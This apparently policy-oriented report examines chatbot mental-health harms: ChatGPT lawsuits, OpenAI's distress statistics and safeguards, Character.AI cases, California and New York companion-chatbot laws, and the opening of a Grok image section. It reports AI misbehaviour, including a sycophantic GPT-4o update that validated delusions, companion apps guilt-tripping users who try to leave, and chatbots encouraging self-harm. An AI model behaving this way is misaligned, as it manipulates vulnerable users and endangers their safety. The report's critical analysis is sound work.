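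Long conversations add to the danger because, as OpenAI acknowledges, parts of ChatGPT's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. The company says ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, then many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules. One plausible reason is that each reply depends on everything before it, so a long and intimate history can outweigh a rule the model learned mostly from short examples. A test that grades only a single reply to a single question would not detect this degradation.

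Users can also come to depend on the chatbot so much that it displaces other people. In a petition published with San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), lawyers suing OpenAI blame this on the chatbot's memory for intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy and constant availability. Most of these features also make the product pleasant to use, so a company has a commercial reason to keep them. The harm goes beyond loneliness, because friends and relatives who no longer hear from someone can't notice when that person is in danger.

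The most direct failure is responding badly when a user expresses suicidal intent. Fortune (2025) described a RAND Corporation study of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The study found that the chatbots generally withheld specific instructions but were inconsistent on less extreme questions whose answers could still hurt someone.

These pathways can reinforce one another. A user who depends on ChatGPT has longer conversations, where the safeguards are weaker, and has fewer people around to contradict a delusion.

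### An update that agreed too much

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it also supported users' delusions.

The cause lay partly in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model writes answers, receives scores for them and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

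The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was "slightly off". None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the expert testers' concerns and released the update.

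OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about another day.

The user trial was a poor check because it measured users' approval, and the model's fault was trying too hard to win that approval. OpenAI has called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's personality block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. The episode shows that a sycophantic model can pass a large company's review, but it does not prove that the update injured anyone. OpenAI does accept that such behaviour raises concerns about mental health.

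### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August that year.

Adam's parents allege that he first used ChatGPT for homework, then began telling it about his mental health, and that it became his "confidant and therapist" (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). They say it sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not, gave him harmful information, and helped him hide signs of an earlier attempt. Fortune reports that, by the parents' count, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, while OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. The parents argue that OpenAI could have stopped these conversations, since it already blocked requests for copyrighted material.

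OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its court filing, it said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)).

Both sides accept that Adam told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and that it sometimes pointed him towards help. They dispute what else it did and whether it contributed to his death, and no court has decided either question. OpenAI's general admission about long conversations makes the parents' account more plausible but does not prove it.

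OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals is evidence that one safeguard was operating, but also a reason to doubt that repeating it was enough. The user's earlier suicidal thoughts are evidence against the idea that ChatGPT started his distress, but a safeguard for people in crisis has to work for people who were already at risk.

The 377 flags matter most for design because, if that count is right, OpenAI's software detected the danger many times but did not respond effectively. Ending the conversation could leave a distressed person alone or send them to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. A better option might be to offer only support and help with reaching another person.

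### Where the California cases stand

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', so that one judge could manage their shared questions. He paused the lawsuits until that judge was assigned. OpenAI supported the coordination and Adam's father opposed it.

Lawyers filed seven of the 12 consolidated ChatGPT product liability cases in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide (Fortune). In the eight cases covered by the original petition, five people, aged 16 to 48, had died, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

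By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, now before Judge Ethan Schulman (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). In one of the newest, Charbel Habib alleges that ChatGPT drew his 15-year-old son Mathias into dark philosophical discussions before the boy's suicide in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, announced two other suits at the same time for people who say they developed psychosis after months of conversations with ChatGPT and are now recovering.

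A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff can win by proving that a defect caused the injury, without proving that the maker was careless. OpenAI argues that this law does not apply because ChatGPT is a service. The families argue that design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are defects. Schulman does not appear to have ruled on the question or set a trial date by early December.

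### OpenAI's figures on distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published unusually detailed figures about users in distress, along with results for a new version of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a five-step process:

1. Define the problem by mapping the types of potential harm.
2. Begin to measure it, using tests, real conversations and user research.
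3. Check the definitions and policies with outside mental health and safety experts.
4. Reduce the risks by retraining the model and changing the product.
5. Keep measuring, and make further changes where needed.

More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI by writing ideal answers, rating responses or giving advice. OpenAI turned its definitions into detailed guides to good and bad responses. It used these guides to train the model and track its performance.

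| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.15% |
| Automated score, August GPT-5 then new GPT-5 | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |
| Fall in undesired responses implied by those scores | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Fall compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% (677 responses) | 52% (630 responses) | 42% (507 responses) |
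| OpenAI's estimate of the fall in real use since August | 65% | 65% | About 80% |

These small percentages represent many people because ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, a figure cited in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025). On that basis, about 1.2 million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 560,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some people in both groups. OpenAI warns that these are early estimates and could change materially.

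A score of 91% on the automated tests means that 91% of the responses followed OpenAI's guides. It does not mean that ChatGPT mishandles 9% of real conversations about suicide, because the tests used deliberately difficult conversations. The clinicians saw a smaller improvement in every category than the tests showed, even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated worse than the August GPT-5 in mental health emergencies. One likely reason for the gap is that OpenAI had trained the model on the same guides that it used for scoring, but the two methods may also have used different conversations.

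The clinicians also agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of their judgements. That is better than the 50% expected if two people each called half the responses good at random. But with this much disagreement, a 97% score can't mean that nearly every clinician would approve of nearly every answer.

OpenAI gives the clinicians' results only as relative reductions. A 52% reduction could mean that bad responses fell from 40 in 100 to about 19, or from four in 100 to about two. A team deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable would need to know the final rate.

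### Newer results and an outside test

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an attempt to deal with warning signs spread over time. A separate model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited period, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. ChatGPT can then answer a harmless-looking question more carefully if the user talked about suicide in another chat the day before.

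In OpenAI's tests of difficult cases, safe responses within one long conversation improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across several conversations, the improvements were 39% and 52% respectively on GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model in May 2026. OpenAI again leaves out the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% safe responses to 60%, or from 60% to 90%.

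The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because a false note that someone was once suicidal could affect how ChatGPT responds to them in later conversations.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran an outside test with less favourable results. They used GPT-5 to turn 18 reported cases in which chatbots may have contributed to severe harm into 2,160 scenarios involving people of different ages, sexes and incomes. In each scenario, a simulated user's condition worsened in stages based on clinical models. Four language models, including GPT-5, replied throughout the conversation.

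Another model, GPT-5-mini, then judged whether each reply made further harm more or less likely. It rated 37% of the graded replies as making things worse and 53% as making them better. In some high-risk scenarios, certain models made things worse more than 70% of the time. The models also tended to do worse with elderly users.

The 37% combines results from four models, and the researchers tested GPT-5 without the helplines and alerts that OpenAI builds around it, so the figure is not ChatGPT's failure rate. The grader saw a description of the scenario but not the earlier messages, so it could have misjudged replies that depended on them. The study is more useful for finding weak spots than for measuring how often ChatGPT fails. For example, a company that tests only with young adults would miss the poorer results for older people.

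### Why most alerts would be wrong

Better replies help only if the system recognises who needs them. Like the emergency screen in a health chatbot, a detector for suicidal planning looks for something rare, so most of its alerts can be wrong. Suppose that 0.15% of a million weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, which is 1,500 people. Now take a detector with two invented error rates. It catches 90% of those people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

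correct alerts = 0.90 × 1,500 = 1,350

false alerts = 0.01 × 998,500 = 9,985

share of alerts that are correct = 1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

About seven out of every eight alerts would be wrong, and the detector would still miss 150 people. The table compares it with a stricter detector, whose rates are also invented.

| Detector | Correct alerts | False alerts | People missed | Alerts that are correct |
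|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 150 | 12% |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 600 | 47% |

OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and says it has to tolerate some false positives. Its real detector probably raises far fewer false alarms than the one in the first row, which would flag about 1.1% of users, seven times the 0.15% that OpenAI reports. But OpenAI has not published the detector's error rates, and its 0.15% estimate also depends on how accurately it can identify these conversations.

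A correct alert identifies someone who has expressed suicidal planning or intent, but many such people will never attempt suicide. An alert is therefore much stronger evidence that someone is in distress than that they will die by suicide.

The harm from a false alert depends on what the alert triggers. If ChatGPT adds a helpline number to a novelist's conversation about a suicidal character, the novelist loses a few seconds. If OpenAI calls the novelist's mother, the call frightens her and reveals a private conversation. A police visit can be humiliating or dangerous, and people who hear about such visits may stop telling the chatbot anything. An alert with 12% accuracy is good enough for showing a helpline number, but not for calling family or sending the police.

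### From a gentler reply to a message to a friend

ChatGPT's safety boundaries range from a change in wording to contact with another person. The mildest is a **changed response**, for which OpenAI trains the model to refuse to give instructions for self-harm, question delusional beliefs gently and encourage contact with other people. This reaches users who would never open a settings page, and a false alarm does little harm. But it depends on the model's safety training, which OpenAI says can weaken in long conversations. A scripted expression of concern can also feel like rejection to someone who only wanted to talk.

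**Routing** sends a conversation to a different model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) describes a plan to move some conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, which spends longer on the context before answering. OpenAI would do this whichever model the user had chosen, because its tests found that reasoning models followed safety rules more consistently. This is a sensible way to use a slower model where it matters most. But the user may notice a sudden change of manner, and someone attached to the old model could find that upsetting.

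**Helplines** give the user a person to talk to. ChatGPT refers people in the United States to 988, the suicide and crisis line, and people in the UK to Samaritans. Elsewhere it uses a directory of local services. The user still has to make the call, so a transcript can contain a hundred referrals without anyone else learning of the danger.

**Break prompts** remind users to take a break during very long sessions. They depend only on time spent, so they don't require a judgement about the user's mental state, and experiments can show whether they change behaviour. They could interrupt a growing dependence, but they are a poor response to someone who has just described a plan to die.

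**Trusted Contact**, which OpenAI began releasing on 7 May 2026, goes furthest because it can tell somebody else. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. An adult user names one other adult, who must accept the invitation within a week.
2. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to reach out first and suggests ways to begin.
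3. A small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact receives a short email, text or in-app message. It gives the general reason and asks them to check in, but includes no details of the chat.

The user can remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

Getting consent in advance answers much of the privacy objection, since the user has chosen who will be contacted and knows what could prompt a message. Human review filters out some of the false alarms. If reviewers approved 90% of the first detector's correct alerts and 5% of its false ones, again using invented rates, they would send 1,215 justified messages and about 499 mistaken ones, so 71% of messages would be justified instead of 12%. But the number of people missed would rise from 150 to 285, because reviewers would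 wrongly reject 135 correct alerts.

The time needed to review alerts also limits how widely a company can use such a system. Across 800 million weekly users, the first detector would raise about 9 million alerts a week. If each alert took five minutes to check, the company would need nearly 19,000 full-time reviewers. A small team can keep up only if the detector is much stricter or few users have enrolled.

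### Privacy, false alarms and missed cases

Trusted Contact will miss many of the people who need it most. Someone the chatbot has cut off from friends may have nobody to name, and a person who has decided to die can remove the contact. Warning users that their contact may get a message is fair, but it could lead them to stop typing. A delay of an hour may be too long. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for how many people enrol, how many messages are mistaken or how often contacts help, so outsiders can't yet judge whether the feature works.

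An alternative is to notify someone without asking the user. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) reserves police referrals for an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, after human review. This distinction is reasonable because a potential victim has not agreed to accept any risk for the sake of the user's privacy, and can't protect themselves from a threat they don't know about.

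Withholding a report can also have terrible consequences. Families of victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, are suing OpenAI over the attacker's violent conversations with ChatGPT. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), new suits allege that public relations officials overrode the safety team's recommendation to refer the account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes the claims about its internal decisions. If they are true, trained staff had already reviewed the account and wanted to act, so the detector had not missed the case.

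For users who may hurt only themselves, the detection figures support a gradual approach. The company can use gentler replies and helplines freely, even when most alerts are wrong. After a human has checked an alert, it can contact a person the user has chosen. It should call emergency services without being asked only when a reviewer sees clear evidence of immediate danger, and accept that some of those calls will be mistaken. A rule against ever calling would protect privacy, but it would leave users who have named no contact with only the chatbot for help.

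Teenagers need different rules because they can't use Trusted Contact and may not be able to judge what they are giving up. OpenAI can alert parents, without showing them the conversation, when its system and its reviewers detect acute distress. This works only if a parent has linked their account to the teenager's, and parents who see no danger have little reason to do so. Charbel Habib said his family had never worried about Mathias using ChatGPT.

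## Character.AI, minors and California's chatbot laws

Parents who think of a chatbot as a homework tool may not notice that their child has become attached to it. Attachment was easier to foresee with Character.AI, because Character Technologies designed the app for conversations with invented characters. Users can talk to a detective, a therapist or someone from a television series, or create their own character. After several families sued over harm to their children, the company stopped users under 18 from chatting freely with the characters. California has passed two laws on chatbots that can act as companions. One took effect in January 2026, and a stricter one takes effect in 2027.

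### How a character becomes a companion

A persona gives a chatbot a name, a history and a manner that are largely consistent across conversations. If the chatbot also remembers earlier conversations, the user can feel known. Role-play goes further, because the user and the character make up a story together, and the character can declare love or jealousy whenever the plot suggests it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of the newer law while it was still a bill, adds that some companion apps send notifications that prolong the exchange and let users design a character's looks and personality.

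Role-play also makes danger harder to detect. A user can speak as a character when talking about wanting to die, and a reply that suits the plot may harm the user. A filter that looks for plain statements of intent could miss the danger, while one that reacts to every dark plot would interrupt a lot of harmless fiction.

Users can become attached to a character even when they know it is artificial. Fraser and colleagues, whom the Assembly committee quotes at length, write that users are often fully aware that they are not talking to a real person and still find the contact emotionally meaningful. They also describe benefits, such as comfort without judgement at any hour, especially for people with little human support. But a companion that never needs anything in return may give young people a poor idea of what to expect from friends.

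About half of teenagers say they have used a companion chatbot, and 11% use one every day, according to figures the committee cites from Minnesota's attorney general.

### The Garcia lawsuit

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies and Google that October. She described the relationship as emotionally and sexually abusive, according to AM 920 The Answer's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. She alleged in her complaint that the company had made its characters seem human, offered them to children without adequate protection and failed to warn families of the danger.

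Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway rejected that defence at this early stage and let the case continue under product liability law. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

For a design team, this means a missing safety boundary could itself count as a defect, whatever the chatbot wrote. But a judge at that stage assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a claim, so Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or contributed to Sewell's death.

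No jury will decide those questions either, because Character.AI and Google settled several lawsuits over harm to minors in January 2026, including the Florida case (AlgeriaTech). The ruling therefore remains one trial judge's preliminary view. The families suing OpenAI in California can cite it, but it doesn't bind the judge in their cases.

Other families have made similar allegations. The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who died by suicide in November 2023, say Character.AI's chatbots manipulated her, isolated her and held sexual conversations with her. A Texas family alleges that chatbots encouraged their autistic teenage son to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents would be a justified response to the limits they had set on his screen time.

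### What Character.AI changed

The company added its limits in stages:

1. In October 2024 it introduced a pop-up that directed users to a suicide helpline when they typed certain phrases, a notice after an hour of use, and a revised reminder that the characters were not real people.
2. In December 2024 it announced a separate model for teenagers, with tighter limits on romantic content.
3. In March 2025 it began offering parents a weekly email showing how long their teenager had spent on the app and which characters they talked to most.
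4. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to reduce that further.

Guide 51 puts safe design first and warnings last, and Character.AI introduced its measures in almost the reverse order. The reminder relied on users to change their own behaviour. The email to parents reached only families whose teenager had set it up, and it left out what the characters had written. Ending open-ended chat was the first measure to remove the hazard, but only for users the company could identify as minors. Teenagers could still use the app to make things such as videos and stories.

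There seems to be little public evidence on how well any of these limits worked. To judge the ban, outsiders would need to know how many minors stayed on by passing as adults, how many moved to another companion app, and how the most attached users coped, because losing a companion can itself cause distress. Phasing out the chats over several weeks was a sensible precaution, though a few weeks may be short for someone who had talked to a character every day for a year.

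### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

Time limits and break reminders are meant to get users to stop, but some companion apps pressure users to stay when they try to leave. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how six popular apps responded to 1,200 goodbyes. They looked for tactics such as making the user feel guilty for leaving, hinting at something the user would miss, ignoring the goodbye, and role-playing physical restraint, for example by grabbing the user's arm.

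Five of the apps used such tactics, in an average of 37% of their replies. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz and 26.5% for Character.AI. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, never used them, which shows that an app can offer a companion without trying to keep users from leaving.

In experiments with about 3,300 US adults, manipulative replies to a goodbye produced up to 14 times as much further activity as neutral ones. The absolute increase was smaller than that multiple suggests, because people do very little after a neutral reply. People kept talking out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment, and some of the tactics made them more likely to say they would quit the app. A company that measures only minutes of use would count these tactics as a success and miss the annoyance they caused some customers.

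The participants were adults, most of whom had no long relationship with the chatbot, so the experiments can't show how a lonely 14-year-old would respond to a character they had known for months. Parents' reports suggest the question matters. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about complaints they had received, including one about chatbots that, in talking to children, claimed to be human and to feel abandoned (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection).

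A team that tests only the break reminder would miss this problem, so it should also test what the character writes when the user tries to follow the reminder.

### Working out who is a child

Rules for minors depend on knowing which users are minors. **Age assurance** means any method of estimating or verifying a user's age, and the methods differ in whose ages they get wrong.

| Method | How it works | Whom it gets wrong | Cost to users |
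|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The user enters a birth date or ticks a box | Any child who lies | Almost none |
| Device signal | The phone or computer passes on an age bracket entered at setup | Children using an adult's device or account | Each app learns the user's age bracket |
| Prediction from behaviour | Software looks for patterns typical of minors | Adults with teenage habits, and the reverse | The company analyses everyone's activity |
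| Selfie | Software estimates age from a face | People within a few years of 18 | The user submits a face scan |
| Identity document | The user photographs a passport or licence | Children who borrow one, adults who have none | The checker handles very sensitive data |
| Cryptographic proof | A digital credential confirms only whether the user is a minor | Anyone whose credential is wrong | The user has to obtain the credential |

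OpenAI began using behavioural age prediction widely in January 2026. ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the user's stated age, patterns of use and the times of day the user is active. It applies its teenage safeguards to accounts it classifies as minors', and adults it misclassifies can regain full access by verifying their age, for example with a selfie.

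Selfie checks can misjudge a user's age. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (2024) tested six programs that estimate age from faces, even the best were wrong by about three years on average on a large set of photographs. Errors were usually larger for women's faces. A three-year error could easily classify a 16-year-old as an adult or a 20-year-old as a child. A company can require an estimated age of, say, 21 before it accepts that someone is over 18. This catches more minors but sends many more young adults to a document check.

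Prediction creates a similar trade-off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an app has a million users and 10% are minors. Its software identifies 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults:

minors identified = 0.90 × 100,000 = 90,000

adults wrongly flagged = 0.05 × 900,000 = 45,000

minors missed = 100,000 − 90,000 = 10,000

One in three flagged accounts belongs to an adult, who must either accept a restricted product or submit a selfie or document. The method can therefore still collect documents from tens of thousands of people, even though it doesn't require them from everyone.

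Those records can leak. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said a breach at a contractor might have exposed identity photographs from about 70,000 users, some of whom had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age. People who ask a chatbot about their sexuality or an illness have particular reason to avoid linking those conversations to a passport, and some would probably stop asking. Deleting the image right after the check reduces the risk of a leak, but users have to trust the company to do it.

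California will rely first on an age signal from the user's device. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operating systems will collect a user's age when an account is set up and pass an age bracket to app developers. When there is no signal, as is often the case in a web browser, the company will need another way to check age. Draft state rules would allow facial analysis, government identification and cryptographic proof, but not self-declaration. This is somewhat inconsistent, because the device signal can itself start as an age that somebody typed in. The signal does, however, make lying harder for a child whose parent sets up the phone.

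### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill (SB) 243 in October 2025 and SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. Both laws apply to any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, even if its maker did not design it for that. Eichen and Leong point out that this definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. Customer service bots and certain video game characters are exempt.

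The table is based on the enacted texts in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Unless the table gives another date, SB 243's duties began on 1 January 2026 and SB 1119's begin on 1 July 2027. The SB 1119 duties in the table apply to companies that let children use their chatbots.

| Duty | SB 243 | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell users the chatbot is AI if they could reasonably think it human, and always tell known minors. Warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Tell children in suitable language, and repeat the notice during long conversations |
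| Breaks | Remind known minors at least every three hours | Give usage reminders, with no fixed interval. Take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot discouraging breaks |
| Time limits | None | By default, one hour per session and two hours a day across the company's chatbots |
| Crisis protocol | Prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services | Add a documented protocol for children. If a threat is credible and imminent, alert a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line |
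| Other parental alerts | None | Notify a parent, if practicable, on learning that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations |
| Reporting | From 1 July 2027, report crisis referrals and protocols to the state every year | Provide a public channel for reporting incidents. Complete an independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before launch if later, then every two years |
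| Liability | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Harmed children can sue for actual losses |

SB 1119 takes effect on 1 January 2027. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including the break reminder every three hours, but most of the replacements start six months later. Read literally, the two laws seem not to require break reminders for minors between January and June 2027. The general disclosure rule and the crisis protocol will still apply, and companies can keep the reminders voluntarily.

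The new time limits are much stronger than a reminder, because only a parent with a linked account can change them. But a child who reaches the two-hour limit on one company's chatbot can open another's. The law also doesn't define when a "single continuous usage session" ends. If a two-minute pause starts a new session, the one-hour limit will do little and the daily limit will provide most of the protection.

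To address attachment, companies must also turn off notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations by default. The law lets users aged 16 and over reopen an old conversation if the company does not use it to build a lasting profile. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have feelings or a special understanding of the child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or suggesting that the child needs to return often. Several of the replies De Freitas and colleagues recorded would break these rules if a child received them, but the rules do not protect adults.

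SB 1119 also requires companies to assess a chatbot's risks to children, including physical injury and severe psychological harm, before releasing a new or substantially changed version, and to take steps that "reasonably mitigate" those risks. Like Microsoft's checklists, the law sets no level of residual risk at which the company must stop.

It does go further than Microsoft's interface rubric in one respect, because companies must test with children and parents, by January 2028 and every two years afterwards, whether they can find and use the safety features. A parent who can find the time limit may still never set up a linked account, so companies should also measure how many parents set one up.

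The reports required by SB 243 will be less informative. They will give the number of times a company referred users to crisis services, but a rise could mean better detection, more false alarms or more people in distress. The law does not require companies to report how many users contacted those services or how many cases the company missed.

### Why supporters want strict defaults

Supporters argue that parents can't be expected to keep up with every new product and setting. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, a campaign group, wrote to the Assembly committee that mandatory defaults reduce this burden. The group also called sycophancy a design choice, not just a side effect. A Stanford study quoted by the committee found that AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. Users also trusted the flattering systems more, which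 suggests why a company might not make its product less sycophantic.

The defaults would probably have the most effect in families that never open the settings page. Unlike Character.AI's weekly email or ChatGPT's linked accounts, they do not depend on a parent recognising the danger first.

Newsom signed SB 243 but not a bill that some child safety groups considered more protective (CalMatters' *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids’ mental health* (2025)). That bill would have kept minors away from any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conversation. During the debate over SB 1119, a teachers' union asked for an explicit ban on simulating friendship or affection with children. The final text bans simulated romance but does not ban simulated friendship outright.

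OpenAI supported SB 1119, saying it combined strong protections with "continued access to useful AI tools" (CalMatters). OpenAI's support doesn't prove that the law is effective or that it is weak. In *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children's Online Safety Bills Into Law* (Hutchinson, 2026), lawyer Kandi Parsons said that companies that pay for safety controls generally prefer their competitors to face the same requirements.

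New York's law bans particular features instead of limiting time. From 1 January 2027, companies may not offer minors any of 12 "unsafe AI companion features", including flattery, emotional appeals and outputs suggesting that the chatbot is human (New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026)). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in October 2026 (Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026)).

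New York also prohibits using personal or health information that a minor shared more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This should make attachment less likely, but the text has no safety exception, so it could prevent a chatbot from considering that a teenager talked about suicide the day before. OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to provide that kind of context. California's memory rule exempts information needed to keep the child safe.

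### Vague rules, unsafe homes and lost help

Industry groups objected that companies could not tell what the California bill prohibited. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a coalition called an early version an important step in the right direction but opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. The coalition later told the committee that the bill's reference to severe psychological harm "to a reasonable child" was nearly impossible to interpret, because children of different ages cope differently. It also called the draft's definition of sycophancy subjective.

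Lawmakers kept the wording about a reasonable child but replaced "excessively sycophantic" with a rule against praise "disproportionate to the context". The new wording is clearer because it concerns what the chatbot writes rather than the company's purpose. People will still disagree about whether, for example, calling a ten-year-old's poem brilliant is disproportionate. A company could ask several teachers and parents to judge the same replies, see how often they agree, and train the chatbot to avoid replies that most of them consider excessive.

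TechNet, a technology trade group, argued that nobody yet knew whether SB 243 was working and that a single set of time limits would not suit every product. The second point has some merit, because a 17-year-old revising for an exam with a general-purpose chatbot could use up the two hours and lose access for the day unless a linked parent changes the limit. The lack of evidence is a reason to measure the results, but waiting for it would have left children with the weaker rules.

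Lawmakers accepted several other objections. They dropped punitive damages and replaced annual audits with one every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032, which helps start-ups but also leaves out small companion apps that may have weak safeguards. If a company negligently failed to set a time limit for 10,000 children, prosecutors could still seek up to $50 million in penalties without showing that any of them was hurt.

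A parental alert can endanger a teenager whose parent is violent, or who has told the chatbot something the parent would punish. The June draft required an alert within 12 hours whenever a linked child faced a substantial risk of harm. The final law limits the initial alert to a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, and prohibits it if alerting the parent could put the child in serious danger. The company may offer a direct connection to a crisis line instead of an alert. If it does alert a parent, it must also tell the child.

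This is a better rule, but someone still has to judge from a conversation whether a home is safe. A home may appear safe because the teenager has never mentioned a parent's violence. The crisis line is the safer choice when the company is unsure, though it leaves a supportive parent unaware of an emergency. A company could reduce the problem by letting teenagers name another trusted adult in advance, as adults can with OpenAI's Trusted Contact.

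The loss of access to help is harder to fix. Newsom vetoed the stricter 2025 bill because he feared it would lead to a total ban for minors. He wrote that young people could not be prepared for a world full of AI "by preventing their use of these tools altogether" (California Legislature's *AB 1064*). New York's Business Council made the same objection to that state's law, saying it would effectively ban minors from essential tools (Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*).

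SB 1119 tries to avoid this by allowing chatbots to give children suitable information about abuse, neglect and bullying. But it also gives companies a reason to exclude children, because those that do are exempt from the time limits, the crisis protocol for children and the audits. They have to determine users' ages and publish how they do it. Exclusion is probably the right result for a product built around romance, but excluding children from a general-purpose chatbot could cut off a teenager who has nobody else to ask.

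Banning minors also makes the age check the main protection. Any child who gets past it is treated as an adult, with no time limit and with the chatbot's memory switched on. A company that bans minors should estimate how many remain, for example by inviting a random sample of users to verify their ages. It should also keep safeguards for all users against self-harm and against chatbots manipulating people who try to say goodbye.

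## Grok's image editing and harm to people who never used it

Age checks and time limits protect only people who use a product, but an image editor can also harm people who have never used it, because a user needs only a photograph of them. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X had the chatbot Grok turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images, which Grok's account posted publicly. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, made Grok and owned X, and both are now part of SpaceX.

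### From a public photograph to an injury

Faking an intimate image of someone used to take several steps, as Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain. The maker had to find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the image in private and then publish it somewhere else. On X, a single public request did all of this. The pathway to harm ran as follows:

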